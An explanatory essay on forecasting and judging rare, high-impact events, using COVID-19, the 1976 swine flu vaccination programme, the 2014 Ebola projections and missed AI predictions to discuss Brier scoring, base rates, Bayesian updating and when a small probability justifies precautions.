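# Predicting extraordinary outcomes in advance, and judging those who missed them

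## What makes an outcome extraordinary and how a forecast of it is scored

An extraordinary outcome is an event far outside recent experience, with very large consequences, that most informed people thought unlikely before it happened. The covid-19 pandemic was one, and the pace of recent progress in artificial intelligence may be another. People disagree beforehand about how likely such an event is, whether anyone can estimate that, and how small a chance still deserves a warning, and afterwards about who should have known. Often they are answering different questions without noticing, and February 2020 is a useful example.

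WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 20 February listed 75,748 confirmed cases worldwide. Of these, 1,073 were outside China, more than half of them on a single cruise ship. The United States had 15. WHO rated the global risk "High".

That same day a group of superforecasters gave a 3% probability that WHO would report more than 200,000 cases one month later. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate results in forecasting tournaments. Many of the professional ones qualified by finishing in the top 1–2% of a government-funded series that ran from 2011 to 2015, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Two weeks after giving the forecast, the group saw no reason to revise it, according to the Winton Centre's *New blog* notice. Between those dates, on 25 February, the White House economic adviser Larry Kudlow said the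 country had "contained" the virus "pretty close to airtight". He was still defending the remark in May, according to Axios' *Kudlow defends claiming U.S. had coronavirus "contained" in February* (2020). Also on 25 February, Nancy Messonnier, who ran the respiratory disease centre at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told reporters to expect the virus to spread in American communities. She asked families to find out what their schools would do in a closure, according to the CDC transcript (2020).

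The probability, the reassurance and the warning contradict one another less than they seem to. Kudlow was describing the present. Messonnier was talking about spread inside one country, and she put no number on its severity, telling reporters it might be reasonably mild or very severe. The superforecasters were talking about a worldwide count on one date. Someone could consistently have accepted both the 3% and Messonnier's warning.

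### Forecast, decision, verdict

A forecast estimates only how likely an event is. What people should have done given that likelihood, and who deserves blame or credit now, are separate questions.

A decision depends on costs as well as on the probability. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L if the disaster came. On average it is worth buying when the probability of the disaster is above C/L, so a 3% probability justifies any precaution that costs less than 3% of the loss. The difference between 3% and 10% matters only for precautions that cost between 3% and 10% of the loss. Decisions also have deadlines that forecasts lack. The Economist's *Will the Wuhan virus become a pandemic?* said that a definite answer was weeks or months away but that health authorities had to plan immediately. In *It's time for a 'no regrets' approach to coronavirus*, published on 4 February,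 Konyndyk (2020) recommended a course of action, and a reader who thought a pandemic unlikely could still have agreed with him.

People judge a statement after they know how things turned out. In May, Kudlow defended having called the virus "contained" by saying that he had spoken from the facts of the time, and that the virus then spread "in ways that virtually no one could have predicted". That is a claim about forecasting, but he was answering a complaint about a reassurance. Even if he was right, it doesn't follow that "contained" was a sensible thing to tell people, because an unlikely disaster may still call for preparation. The Slate Star Codex post *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* relies on this distinction. It argues that the scale of the pandemic was hard to predict in mid-February, but still blames the press.

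Hindsight bias also distorts verdicts on forecasts, because it makes a known outcome look more predictable than it was. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) opens with a Latin epigram from 1607 about how people call a man wise when his bad plan happens to turn out well, and call a prudent man a fool when his plan turns out badly.

### Rare, extraordinary and unimagined

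An event can be very improbable without being extraordinary in the sense used here. Any particular lottery ticket is far less likely to win than most disasters are to happen, but anyone can compute the odds, somebody wins regularly, and a win changes little in the wider world. At the other extreme are events that nobody had imagined. Nobody could have given them a probability, so there are no forecasts to score.

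Pandemics were never in that class. Messonnier told reporters that at any time in her 25 years at CDC, public health officials would have described "something exactly like this" if asked what they feared. The agency had run two pandemic influenza exercises in the previous two years. Its 2017 guidelines on school closures and similar measures drew on nearly 200 journal articles.

Nobody knew which outbreak it would be, when it would come or how large it would grow. BuzzFeed News' *Three Scenarios — From China Containment To Global Pandemic — Of How The Coronavirus Could End* gave a range from a repeat of SARS, the related coronavirus that killed 774 people in 2003, to a repeat of the 1918 influenza, which killed at least 50 million. The higher death toll is about 65,000 times the lower. In Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19*, the psychologist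 Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, later credited the experts with warning well of the fundamental danger but suggested they may have been less adept at following the crisis as it changed.

Whether an outcome is surprising therefore depends on how it is described. Many specialists expected "a serious respiratory pandemic at some point this century", but "more than 200,000 reported cases of this virus by 20 March" was given a 3% chance. The same outbreak made both descriptions true.

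The description also affects the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The base rate is the usual starting point for a forecast, but it is unreliable for extraordinary outcomes. If a forecaster counts covid among outbreaks of newly discovered coronaviruses, the obvious precedents are SARS and MERS, neither of which became a pandemic. If the forecaster counts it among respiratory viruses already spreading between people in several countries, the precedents include the 1918 flu. Either choice is defensible, but both leave so few cases that adding or removing one changes the base rate a good deal.

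### Scoring a probability

The commonest way to score a probability for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces to a 1950 paper by Brier. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the difference. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 3% scores (0.03 − 1)², or 0.941, if the event happens and 0.0009 if it does not. A forecaster who said 10% scores 0.81 or 0.01. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) does this, and there the 3% forecast would cost 1.88.)

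The last two columns below show the average score over a hundred questions for a forecaster who gives the same answer to all of them.

| Stated probability | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average if 3 in 100 happen | Average if 10 in 100 happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.0300 | 0.1000 |
| 3% | 0.941 | 0.0009 | 0.0291 | 0.0949 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.0340 | 0.0900 |

In each of those columns the best score belongs to the forecaster whose number matches the frequency. That is no accident of the figures. If an event has true probability p and a forecaster announces x, the expected Brier score is

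$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2 \;=\; p(1-p)+(x-p)^2.$$

The forecaster has no control over the first term on the right. The second is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise, so someone who believes p does best by announcing p. A scoring rule is proper if no other answer does better than the honest one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines it as strictly proper if every other answer does worse. Brier himself remarked that forecasters could not game his score, according to *Classifier Calibration* (2021).

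Other plausible-looking rules fail this test, and they fail worst at low probabilities. One such rule sets the penalty as the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. A forecaster who believes 10% then expects a penalty of 0.18 if she reports 10%, but only 0.10 if she reports 0%. Under that rule, she does best to report 0% whenever she believes the probability is below 50%, which is a bad incentive for people who watch for disasters. Counting a forecast as right or wrong according to which side of 50% it falls on is proper but not strictly proper, because 3%, 10% and 49% all get the same score.

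The Brier score has its own weakness with rare events, as the first two rows of the table show. If 3 events in 100 happen, a forecaster who correctly says 3% beats one who always says 0% by only 0.0009 a question on average. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, separates them far more, because its penalty for saying 0% about something that then happens is infinite.

A low average score requires both calibration and refinement. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about one in ten of the events a forecaster calls 10% likely should happen. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) uses "refinement" for the other component, which measures how well the forecasts sort the cases. Suppose three of a hundred outbreaks go global. A forecaster who says 3% every time is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't show which outbreaks are more likely to spread.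 Another forecaster says 15% for twenty outbreaks, including the three that go global, and 0% for the rest. She is just as well calibrated, but her average score is 0.0255, lower than his 0.0291.

### What one result can show

A single event cannot show that a 3% forecast was wrong, because calibration is a property of a set of forecasts and events with a 3% chance do sometimes happen. The event is still some evidence. If two forecasters seemed equally reliable beforehand, and one said 3% and the other 10%, the event shifts the odds toward the second forecaster by a factor of 3.3 (0.10 divided by 0.03). Each non-event shifts them back by a factor of only 1.08 (0.97 divided by 0.90), so it takes about sixteen non-events to cancel one event. A forecaster who says 3% can therefore look slightly better than a rival for years and lose that lead after one event, even if 3% was correct.

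Even a long record is of limited help in judging a forecaster. If a forecaster correctly gives each of twenty independent events a 3% chance, there is a 54% chance that none of them will happen. Twenty forecasts about the same outbreak help even less, because they tend to be wrong together.

A flat 0% is the exception, since one occurrence refutes it.

People often judge forecasts more coarsely, as misses or false alarms. A miss is an event that happened without a prediction or warning, and a false alarm is a prediction or warning of an event that didn't happen. Applying these terms to probabilities requires choosing a level that counts as an alarm. If that level is 5%, a 3% forecast followed by a pandemic is a miss, while a 10% forecast would have been a successful warning. But if a forecaster is well calibrated, nine in ten of her 10% warnings should turn out to be false alarms.

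Warnings that don't state a probability are harder to judge. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned about Ebola and quoted an official projection of a million cases by the end of the year; there were about 30,000. Slate Star Codex does not hold this against her, partly because her point was that the epidemic might be terrible, and partly because alarms like hers may have helped to contain it. Both points are fair, but they would also excuse almost any false alarm, which is one reason to record a probability when the warning is made.

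### What forecasters and commentators produce

Here, a forecaster is someone who makes dated, checkable predictions, usually with probabilities. Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020) asked for such predictions. It offered five ranges of case numbers, named WHO as the source and 20 March as the date, and drew 3,268 forecasts from 831 people. When WHO began reporting clinically diagnosed cases alongside laboratory-confirmed ones, the organisers added a note about which would count. Such detailed rules let someone who wasn't involved score the forecasts afterwards. The scores measure only how well people predicted reported cases, which depend on testing as well as on the virus.

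Commentators interpret events for an audience, usually without giving probabilities or dates. On 31 January 2020 the news site Vox asked in a tweet whether the virus was going to be a deadly pandemic, and answered "No." (Vox deleted the tweet in March, but an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner preserves the text.) Taken literally, that is a forecast of 0%, and the pandemic proved it wrong. But if Vox meant "probably not", it could have meant 3% or 40%, and nobody can score the forecast. Arguments about AI have the same problem. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist of apparently having thought, at each new model in OpenAI's GPT series, that further gains were implausible. To check this, a reader must first turn Pinker's prose into forecasts, and Pinker may not accept the translation.

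People who have thought hard about extraordinary outcomes disagree about which of these failings matters, and they tend to take one of four positions. The first is that most predicted upheavals never come, so a forecaster who relies on base rates and discounts dramatic claims will usually be right. Slate Star Codex takes the second, that a small chance of disaster was reason enough to act, whatever the exact probability. The third, a statistical objection, is that a yes-or-no probability is the wrong thing to forecast when a few enormous cases account for most of the harm, because the size of the event matters more than whether it crosses some threshold. The fourth is that anyone willing to follow trends to an uncomfortable conclusion could have seen the outcome coming. The journalist Dylan Matthews came to this view late. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he recalls that in 2015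 he dismissed whatever took too many imaginative leaps to think about, and he now believes the habit made him bad at prediction.

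## The view that most predicted upheavals never come

People online sum up this view as "nothing ever happens". Zucker rejects the slogan in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, but he agrees that most predicted catastrophes don't arrive, that most breathless claims are wrong, and that on most days it is a reasonable default to expect things to go on roughly as they were. People who hold the view can accept that upheavals are possible, but they think people announce far more of them than occur, and that a forecaster who hears of a new one should therefore start from how often such announcements have come true.

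The Brier score rewards the habit of dismissing predicted upheavals. Suppose 3% of them come. A forecaster who always says 0% will score only 0.0009 worse per question, on average, than one who always says 3%. One who always says 20% will score 0.0289 worse, about 32 times as much. When the true probability is small, a forecast can be too high by much more than it can be too low, so an excitable forecaster can lose far more than a complacent one.

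The 3% is only an illustration. A complete list of announced upheavals would show how low the true figure is, but nobody seems to have compiled one. Zucker finds some support in the study of social programmes. The sociologist Peter Rossi spent decades evaluating them and concluded that the expected net impact of any large one is about zero. Later trials have often supported his conclusion. Microloans, for example, were hailed as a breakthrough against poverty but had modest effects or none. But Rossi also held that researchers only evaluate the programmes that are likely to fail. He thought Social Security was the most successful programme of all, and nobody had evaluated it rigorously because its effect was so obvious. Lists of failed predictions may have the same defect if their compilers leave out the changes that everybody now takes for granted.

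### Experts against simple extrapolation

Better evidence comes from a study that Philip Tetlock ran for almost twenty years, before he identified the superforecasters. He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and asked them questions such as whether apartheid would end peacefully and whether Quebec would leave Canada. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts spread ten points over three possible outcomes for each question. For economic growth, the outcomes might be less than 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and more than 3.25%.

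*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions, but a press account that ayjay (2010) quotes gives 82,361. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure comes from counting each of the three ratings separately, since a third of it is about 27,500.

The experts typically had a doctorate and twelve years' experience, but they barely beat a rule that gives every outcome a one-in-three chance. Simple algorithms that projected the recent past forward beat the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin. Knowing a subject raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for the general public, did far worse than the experts. Collins concludes that political observers who know the base rates should predict the most common outcome. The Forecasting Research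 Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters also failed to beat a "no change" rule in a 2022 tournament.

One of Tetlock's exercises suggests how well-informed people come to expect too much upheaval. He asked some of the experts whether Canada would break up, then divided the question into detailed scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. Their probabilities added up to 1 on the plain question, as they should, but to an average of 1.58 across the scenarios. The worst totals, averaging 2.09, came from the experts he called foxes, who piece together many small ideas and did best in the rest of the study. Anyone who spends years working out how a catastrophe could unfold risks overestimating its probability in the same way.

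Some experts defended their wrong forecasts as the right mistake to make, arguing that it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scoring in several ways to allow for this, but the hedgehogs, his name for experts who apply one big idea to everything, still scored worse than the foxes.

This evidence is weaker for extraordinary outcomes than for ordinary ones. An expert who foresaw a depression and an expert who foresaw 1.5% growth would have favoured the same answer category. The economist Bryan Caplan also complained that the design made the one-in-three rule look too good, because the questions were hard and left out absurd answers that any expert would have dismissed. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the experts had little incentive to do their best, since Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners or losers. The later government-funded tournament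 was a real competition, and the best forecasters did much better in it. But its organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, so success there is little evidence of how well anyone judges a 1% chance.

### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began to fall ill with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go into hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. CDC found swine flu in samples from him and three other men. The virus resembled the one that specialists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reports that by March investigators knew of one death, thirteen sick men and up to 500 infected recruits, all at Fort Dix. They had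 looked elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad, and found no other spread between people.

CDC's advisory committee on immunization met on 10 March. One influenza specialist, Edwin Kilbourne, thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others seem to have put the chance between 2% and 20%, but they never argued over the numbers at the meeting and told Neustadt and Fineberg about them only afterwards. Three days later CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memorandum in which he called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility". On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the White House budget director that "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976".

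Within five days, a chance of perhaps one in ten was being treated as a certainty, and the predicted pandemic was assumed to be as severe as that of 1918, which few of the committee expected. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some members may have had separate probabilities in mind for spread and severity. If both were 2%, the chance of another 1918 was one in 2,500. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, wrote that CDC had deliberately played down the comparison with 1918, but the second item on the memorandum's list of facts was that the 1918 pandemic had killed 450,000 Americans.

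Congress provided $135 million to vaccinate the entire population before the winter. Injections began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had been vaccinated by 16 December, when officials suspended the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and occasionally fatal illness. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine is very unlikely to have prevented it, because nobody had found the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix before the injections started.

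The people who raised this alarm were reasoning from base rates too. Kilbourne had just pointed out in the New York Times that pandemics had come at eleven-year intervals, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Sencer recalled a committee member's argument that a pandemic had always followed the discovery of a new strain. But Neustadt and Fineberg point out that the history of how pandemics spread was mostly conjecture, apart from 1918, 1957 and 1968. There were also precedents on the other side. In 1974 and 1975 two Americans had caught swine flu from pigs, and neither infection had spread beyond families who had contact with the animals. At Fort Dix, however, the virus had passed between soldiers, so those precedents did not fit well either. Both sides could have claimed to be staying near the base rate.

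### Ebola in 2014

By the end of August 2014, WHO had counted 3,685 Ebola cases in West Africa, and the number in Liberia was doubling every 15 to 20 days. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) extended this trend for CDC in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported ones, if nobody stepped up the response and people went on behaving as before. The final count, which also included Guinea, was 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths, according to CDC's *2014-2016 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*.

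Nearly all of the error came from Liberia. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the original projection with reported cases on 27 December. The model had projected 226,000 cases for Liberia, 28 times the 8,012 reported. For Sierra Leone it had projected too few, 7,600 against 9,409 reported. At Liberia's rate of doubling, a 28-fold error builds up in only ten to fourteen weeks. Over the first two weeks the model had been accurate to within 9% in both countries. Meltzer and colleagues had themselves warned that it might be wiser to project no more than about three months ahead, and the 550,000 figure was for a date nearly five months ahead.

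It is debatable whether this was a failed prediction. The projection assumed that nothing more would be done, and Meltzer and colleagues wrote that its higher figures would become very unlikely as help arrived. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) lists the measures that followed, including new treatment units, home care kits and community education. The response may not account for the whole difference, though. Meltzer and colleagues had also written that a spontaneous change in burial practices, or in contact with the sick, could upset the trend.

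The case is a problem for the argument from base rates, because when people heed a warning and prevent a disaster, they also remove the evidence that the warning was needed. Anyone who counts every averted disaster as a false alarm will conclude that warnings are nearly always wrong. The low rate at which disasters follow warnings is the right one to use for an onlooker who only wants to know whether a disaster will happen, assuming others respond as they usually do, but it misleads people who are deciding whether to respond.

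### Dates set for artificial intelligence

People have been predicting AI milestones too early almost since the field began. In 1958 two of its founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took nearly forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years, but in 1985 they still couldn't. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none at the end of 2020.

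A sceptic who bet against each of these dates would have won every time. But the chess prediction did eventually come true, and it fits a defence that Tetlock and colleagues call "off-on-timing", which is that the event hasn't happened yet but will. Forecasters who can always use this defence can never be wrong, which is a good reason to score the date they gave. Still, anyone who decided in 1968 that computers would never beat the best players was also mistaken. A missed date is strong evidence that the forecaster misjudged the pace of progress, but much weaker evidence that the event will never happen.

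### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. As a case for expecting continuity, it goes as follows.

1. Events of the predicted kind are rare, so a forecaster should give the prediction a low probability before looking at the details.
2. A piece of evidence should raise that probability only to the extent that it is likelier to turn up when the prediction is true than when it is false.
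3. The evidence that people offer for a coming upheaval usually turns up fairly often when no upheaval follows.
4. Therefore the prediction usually remains improbable after the forecaster has considered the evidence.

The premise about how far evidence should move a forecaster is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after} \;=\; \text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence if true})}{P(\text{evidence if false})}.$$

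Suppose one worrying outbreak in a hundred becomes a pandemic, and some warning sign appears in 80% of those that do and 10% of those that don't. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds of a pandemic by 8, from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7.5%. The sign is good evidence, since it would raise a probability of 50% to 89%, but a pandemic is still unlikely.

Several unremarkable signs can together amount to extraordinary evidence, though. Three signs, each five times likelier if the prediction is true than if it is false, multiply the odds by 125 and raise that 1% to 56%, provided they are independent of one another. The argument therefore doesn't justify a sceptic in insisting on one overwhelming proof.

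The weak point of this view is its low starting probability. Estimating that probability requires a class of comparable cases, and in 1976 different classes suggested different probabilities. Where nothing comparable has happened before, there may be no class at all, which is a reason to be unsure of the probability rather than to think it low. Zucker thinks experts in that position too often fall back on "nothing ever happens" until the evidence is incontrovertible.

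Even where the argument succeeds, it only establishes what to believe, and a 7.5% chance may still justify an expensive precaution. The members of the 1976 committee could consistently think a pandemic unlikely and vote to have the vaccine made. One member, Russell Alexander, asked at what point in the disease's progress, or lack of it, they should stop preparing to inject everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him, according to a reporter who was in the room.

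### The guard who always says it is the wind

The best-known objection to relying on base rates is Scott Alexander's *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. It describes a security guard in a building that thieves might rob once every decade or two. Whenever he hears a noise, it turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock labeled "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS". He says "wind" whether or not there are robbers, so under Bayes' rule his report multiplies the odds of a robbery by exactly 1 and gives listeners no information.

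People may mistake experts' repetition of the base rate for new evidence, and Alexander considers this the more dangerous effect. Someone who is 99.9% sure that a new disease won't become a pandemic might consult several experts, hear them all agree, and become 99.999% sure. That increase requires evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 100, and the experts have supplied no evidence if they were only repeating the base rate.

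Institutions can also select for such experts. In another of his stories, a queen employs vulcanologists to watch a volcano that has a one in a thousand chance of erupting each year. Some study the lava and occasionally raise false alarms. The others secretly consult a rock bearing the words "The volcano is not erupting." The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the confident, and after five hundred years only the rock's followers are left to advise her successor. At those odds, they have a 61% chance of being right every year for all five centuries.

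Alexander goes too far when he gives the best Brier score of all to a futurist who denies every predicted upheaval. That can only happen if the futurist's rivals are poor at telling real changes from hype. A rival who could narrow the field even roughly, like the forecaster who picked out twenty suspect outbreaks in a hundred, would beat him. In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi also objects to the guard's story because it assumes that a guard is there to know whether there are robbers, when even a guard who never looks up from his crossword may deter them.

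A more damaging reply is that the guard was right to expect the wind and failed at his job only when he stopped checking. A doctor in the same essay examines her patients, runs tests and nearly always finds nothing, and she becomes useless only when she stops testing. Alexander could accept most of this. He tells readers who are often tempted by strange ideas to cherish the rock, and he objects to experts who pass its message off as their own research.

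Tetlock's work provides much of the best evidence for starting from continuity, but it also supports the reply, because he found that people stay with their starting point too long. Collins reports that when events surprised the foxes, they moved their probabilities about 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, while the hedgehogs moved theirs 19% as far. In the later tournament, forecasters lost accuracy by both overreacting and underreacting to news, and Tetlock and colleagues found that underreaction was the bigger problem.

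The officials of 1976 did much the same thing from the opposite starting point. They began with an alarming base rate, and then months passed without an outbreak anywhere else. Each of those months was evidence, but the officials had never decided what evidence would change the plan. Neustadt and Fineberg list this among the programme's main faults.

But checking helps only if the evidence arrives in time. The volcano in Alexander's story gives no obvious sign until it is too late. CDC's staff similarly worried about leaving the vaccine in storage until an outbreak appeared. Immunity took two weeks to develop after an injection, while an infected person fell ill within days. The staff feared that air travel would spread the virus across the country before the vaccine could protect anyone.

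## The view that a small chance of disaster was reason enough to act

In April 2020, two years before he wrote about the guard, Alexander argued on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, that people who criticized the press for failing to predict the pandemic were letting journalists off too lightly. Nobody could reliably have said in February how large the pandemic would be, but he thought the chance of a catastrophe, though small, was already high enough that journalists should have told readers to prepare.

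He starts by arguing that the disaster was hard to predict. Besides the superforecasters' 3%, he cites the stock market's record high on 12 February and the fact that almost no one, himself included, publicly predicted a nightmare, though doing so could have won them lasting fame. This silence is weak evidence, because people also keep quiet to avoid looking foolish. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist whom he praises, later said that she had held back in print.

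He then argues that nobody could reasonably have put the chance of disaster much below 10%, since Wuhan was already under total lockdown. This is compatible with his view that the superforecasters were forecasting about as well as anyone could, because their 3% covered only cases reported within a month. Greenberg (2020) looked up longer-range forecasts on 25 February. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 50% chance that at least 6.3 million people would catch the virus by the end of the year, and a 9% chance that at least a billion would. If 1% of a billion infected people died, the toll would be ten million. So any journalist who looked could have found a figure close to Alexander's 10%.

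Alexander once asked users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning how likely cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, was to work. Frequent users, many of whom had paid for the service, gave it a 12% chance. A control group with no interest in cryonics gave it 15%. He infers that the two groups agreed about the odds but disagreed about whether those odds made cryonics worth paying for.

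He concludes that journalists reasoned badly under uncertainty, dismissing the possibility of a pandemic until somebody proved it was coming. In his view, those who said they had relied on experts should have asked how confident the experts were. If the experts were 90% sure there would be no pandemic, the headline should have been the 10% chance of one.

He is guessing at what journalists were thinking, but some people who misjudged the virus described their own mistakes similarly. A writer for UnHerd, who made a similar case later that April, had published a January article headlined "China's coronavirus will not be the next Black Death". That was a safe prediction, but the writer later wondered why the article hadn't also called for stockpiling protective equipment. In *On "armchair epidemiology"*, the computer scientist Aaronson recalls a friend asking him on 4 February what precautions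 to take. He took two minutes to reply that ordinary flu was a much greater risk, though the virus was worth watching. He later called this strictly "correct", but regretted that he hadn't listened enough to people who were worried, and hadn't done enough when he did listen.

### Piper and Tufekci

Piper's article appeared on 6 February 2020, when China had reported 24,324 cases. She pointed out that the true number might be higher, because crowded hospitals in Wuhan were testing only the most severe cases. It was unclear whether China could control the outbreak, or whether countries with weak health systems could avoid one like Wuhan's. She thought this was far too much uncertainty to tell people not to worry. She wrote that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic, but that scenario is still in play". A later article urged readers to buy food and essential supplies.

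Alexander says that if "likely won't" was a prediction, she got it wrong, but that her advice was exactly right. He is a little hard on the prediction, since a single pandemic can't refute "likely won't". A more serious weakness is that, as Zucker points out, the worst outcome she mentioned was a death toll in the tens of thousands, and millions died. Her advice was still sound, because extra food costs so little that buying it would have been sensible even for a much smaller disaster.

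Alexander's other main example is Tufekci. *Yes, we should panic*, by the blogger digby, quotes her 2014 essay on Ebola at length. Tufekci thought the chance of Ebola in the United States was "infinitesimal" and criticised the media for dwelling on it. She was worried about West Africa, where she called containment "a no-brainer, and not that expensive", but said it was possible only if governments acted at once. She did not need to predict how the epidemic would go, because an effective, inexpensive measure against a catastrophe is worth taking even if the catastrophe is very unlikely.

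Alexander says she did the same with covid, warning only that it might be terrible, but that doesn't match what she wrote. In Scientific American's *Preparing for Coronavirus to Strike the U.S.*, published in late February, she called the global spread of the virus "almost inevitable". Health officials had been able to find and isolate everyone infected with SARS, but they could not do this with covid because many people's symptoms were too mild to notice. By March she was calling the pandemic "predictable and predicted" in Defense One's *It Wasn't Just Trump Who Got It Wrong* (2020). Like Alexander, she faulted the press for its reasoning, but she rejected his premise that the outcome was hard to foresee.

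Her advice didn't depend on her being right about the spread, though. She told households to get a flu shot and buy two or three weeks' worth of food they would eat anyway. If the virus never came, she said, "you can just eat your pantry".

### The probability at which a precaution pays

The rule that a precaution costing C is worth buying when the probability of a loss L is above C/L assumes that it would prevent the whole loss. Most precautions prevent only part. Let p be the probability of disaster and e the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent. Someone who does nothing loses pL on average. Someone who takes the precaution pays C and still loses p(1 − e)L on average. The precaution is the cheaper choice when

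$$C+p(1-e)L \;<\; pL, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \;>\; \frac{C}{eL}.$$

Suppose the precaution costs 1, the disaster would cost 100, and the precaution would halve the damage. The precaution is then worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2%.

| Probability of disaster | Average cost of doing nothing | Average cost with the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.5 |
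| 2% | 2 | 2 |
| 3% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 |

A forecaster who puts the chance of disaster at 3% and one who puts it at 10% should both take this precaution, even though their estimates differ by more than a factor of three. The second expects to gain 4 from it and the first only 0.5, so the second should be willing to take further measures that the first would refuse.

The same arithmetic shows when Alexander is right that people can be uncertain about the world without being uncertain about what to do. Someone who knows only that the probability is between 3% and 30% doesn't need to narrow that range before acting, because all of it is above the 2% threshold. If the precaution cost five times as much, the threshold would be 10%, which is inside the range, and a better forecast would be worth waiting for if there was time.

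The loss, L, is often harder to estimate than its probability, p. A healthy thirty-year-old in February 2020 might have put her own likely loss from the virus close to zero and seen no reason to prepare. Tufekci answered that most of the benefit of preparing would go to other people. Someone with food at home can stay there, which leaves deliveries for the elderly and hospital beds for the sick, so the estimate should include the whole community's loss. Tufekci also warned against estimating that loss by multiplying cases by a fatality rate, because hospitals run with little spare capacity. Once they are full, people also die of heart attacks and traffic injuries that doctors would normally treat, and a second epidemic on top of a flu season can do far more than twice the harm of the first.

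### Lockdowns and disputed costs

If the precaution prevents only a tenth of the loss instead of half, the threshold rises from 2% to 10%. If it also costs 5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 50%. If C exceeds eL, the precaution isn't worth taking even if the disaster is certain.

People disagreed about lockdowns partly over the danger of the virus and partly over the harm that the response could do. On 31 January 2020, the Los Angeles Times op-ed *International overreaction to the coronavirus is more dangerous than the virus itself* (2020) argued that frightened people in China were rushing to hospital at the first sniffle and waiting for hours among patients who really had the virus. It asked how many people were dying of heart attacks because hospitals were attending only to the virus. In mid-March, RealClearPolicy's *Compared To What* (2020) argued that a 0.12% chance of dying from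 the virus, ten thousand times the rate at that point, was preferable to the economic destruction that panic was causing. Across the whole American population, that risk would mean about 400,000 deaths.

Alexander's diagnosis doesn't fit either writer well, because neither was waiting for proof. Both weighed the harm from caution against the harm from the disease, as he says people should, and reached the opposite conclusion from his.

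They may still have weighed them badly. Tufekci's point about full hospitals also applies to the op-ed's heart attack patients, who would go untreated if an unchecked epidemic filled the wards. Some of these patients could die with or without precautions, so only the difference in deaths counts against precautions. Likewise, frightened people stop travelling and eating out even without government orders, so only the additional economic damage from a lockdown belongs in C.

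How well such measures would work was also uncertain. Tufekci noted that during the 2003 SARS epidemic, control measures cut the number of people each patient infected from about three to 0.04. But SARS patients reliably ran a fever, which made them easy to find, and she thought covid patients would be much harder to isolate. In Hong Kong, residents began wearing masks and distancing in January without waiting for their government, and the city had only about 360 cases in late March, when New York had more than 15,000. This is some evidence that the measures worked, although the two cities differed in many other ways.

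Alexander never estimates C or e for a lockdown. He says quarantine and social distancing would be worthwhile if they had a 10 or 20% chance of averting catastrophe, and he takes those percentages from the chance of a pandemic. But the chance of averting a pandemic equals the chance of having one only if the measures are certain to work. If they had an even chance of working, a 10% chance of a pandemic would give them a 5% chance of averting one. He makes a similar slip about masks, where he guesses an 80% chance that they work and then treats this as an 80% chance of stopping the pandemic.

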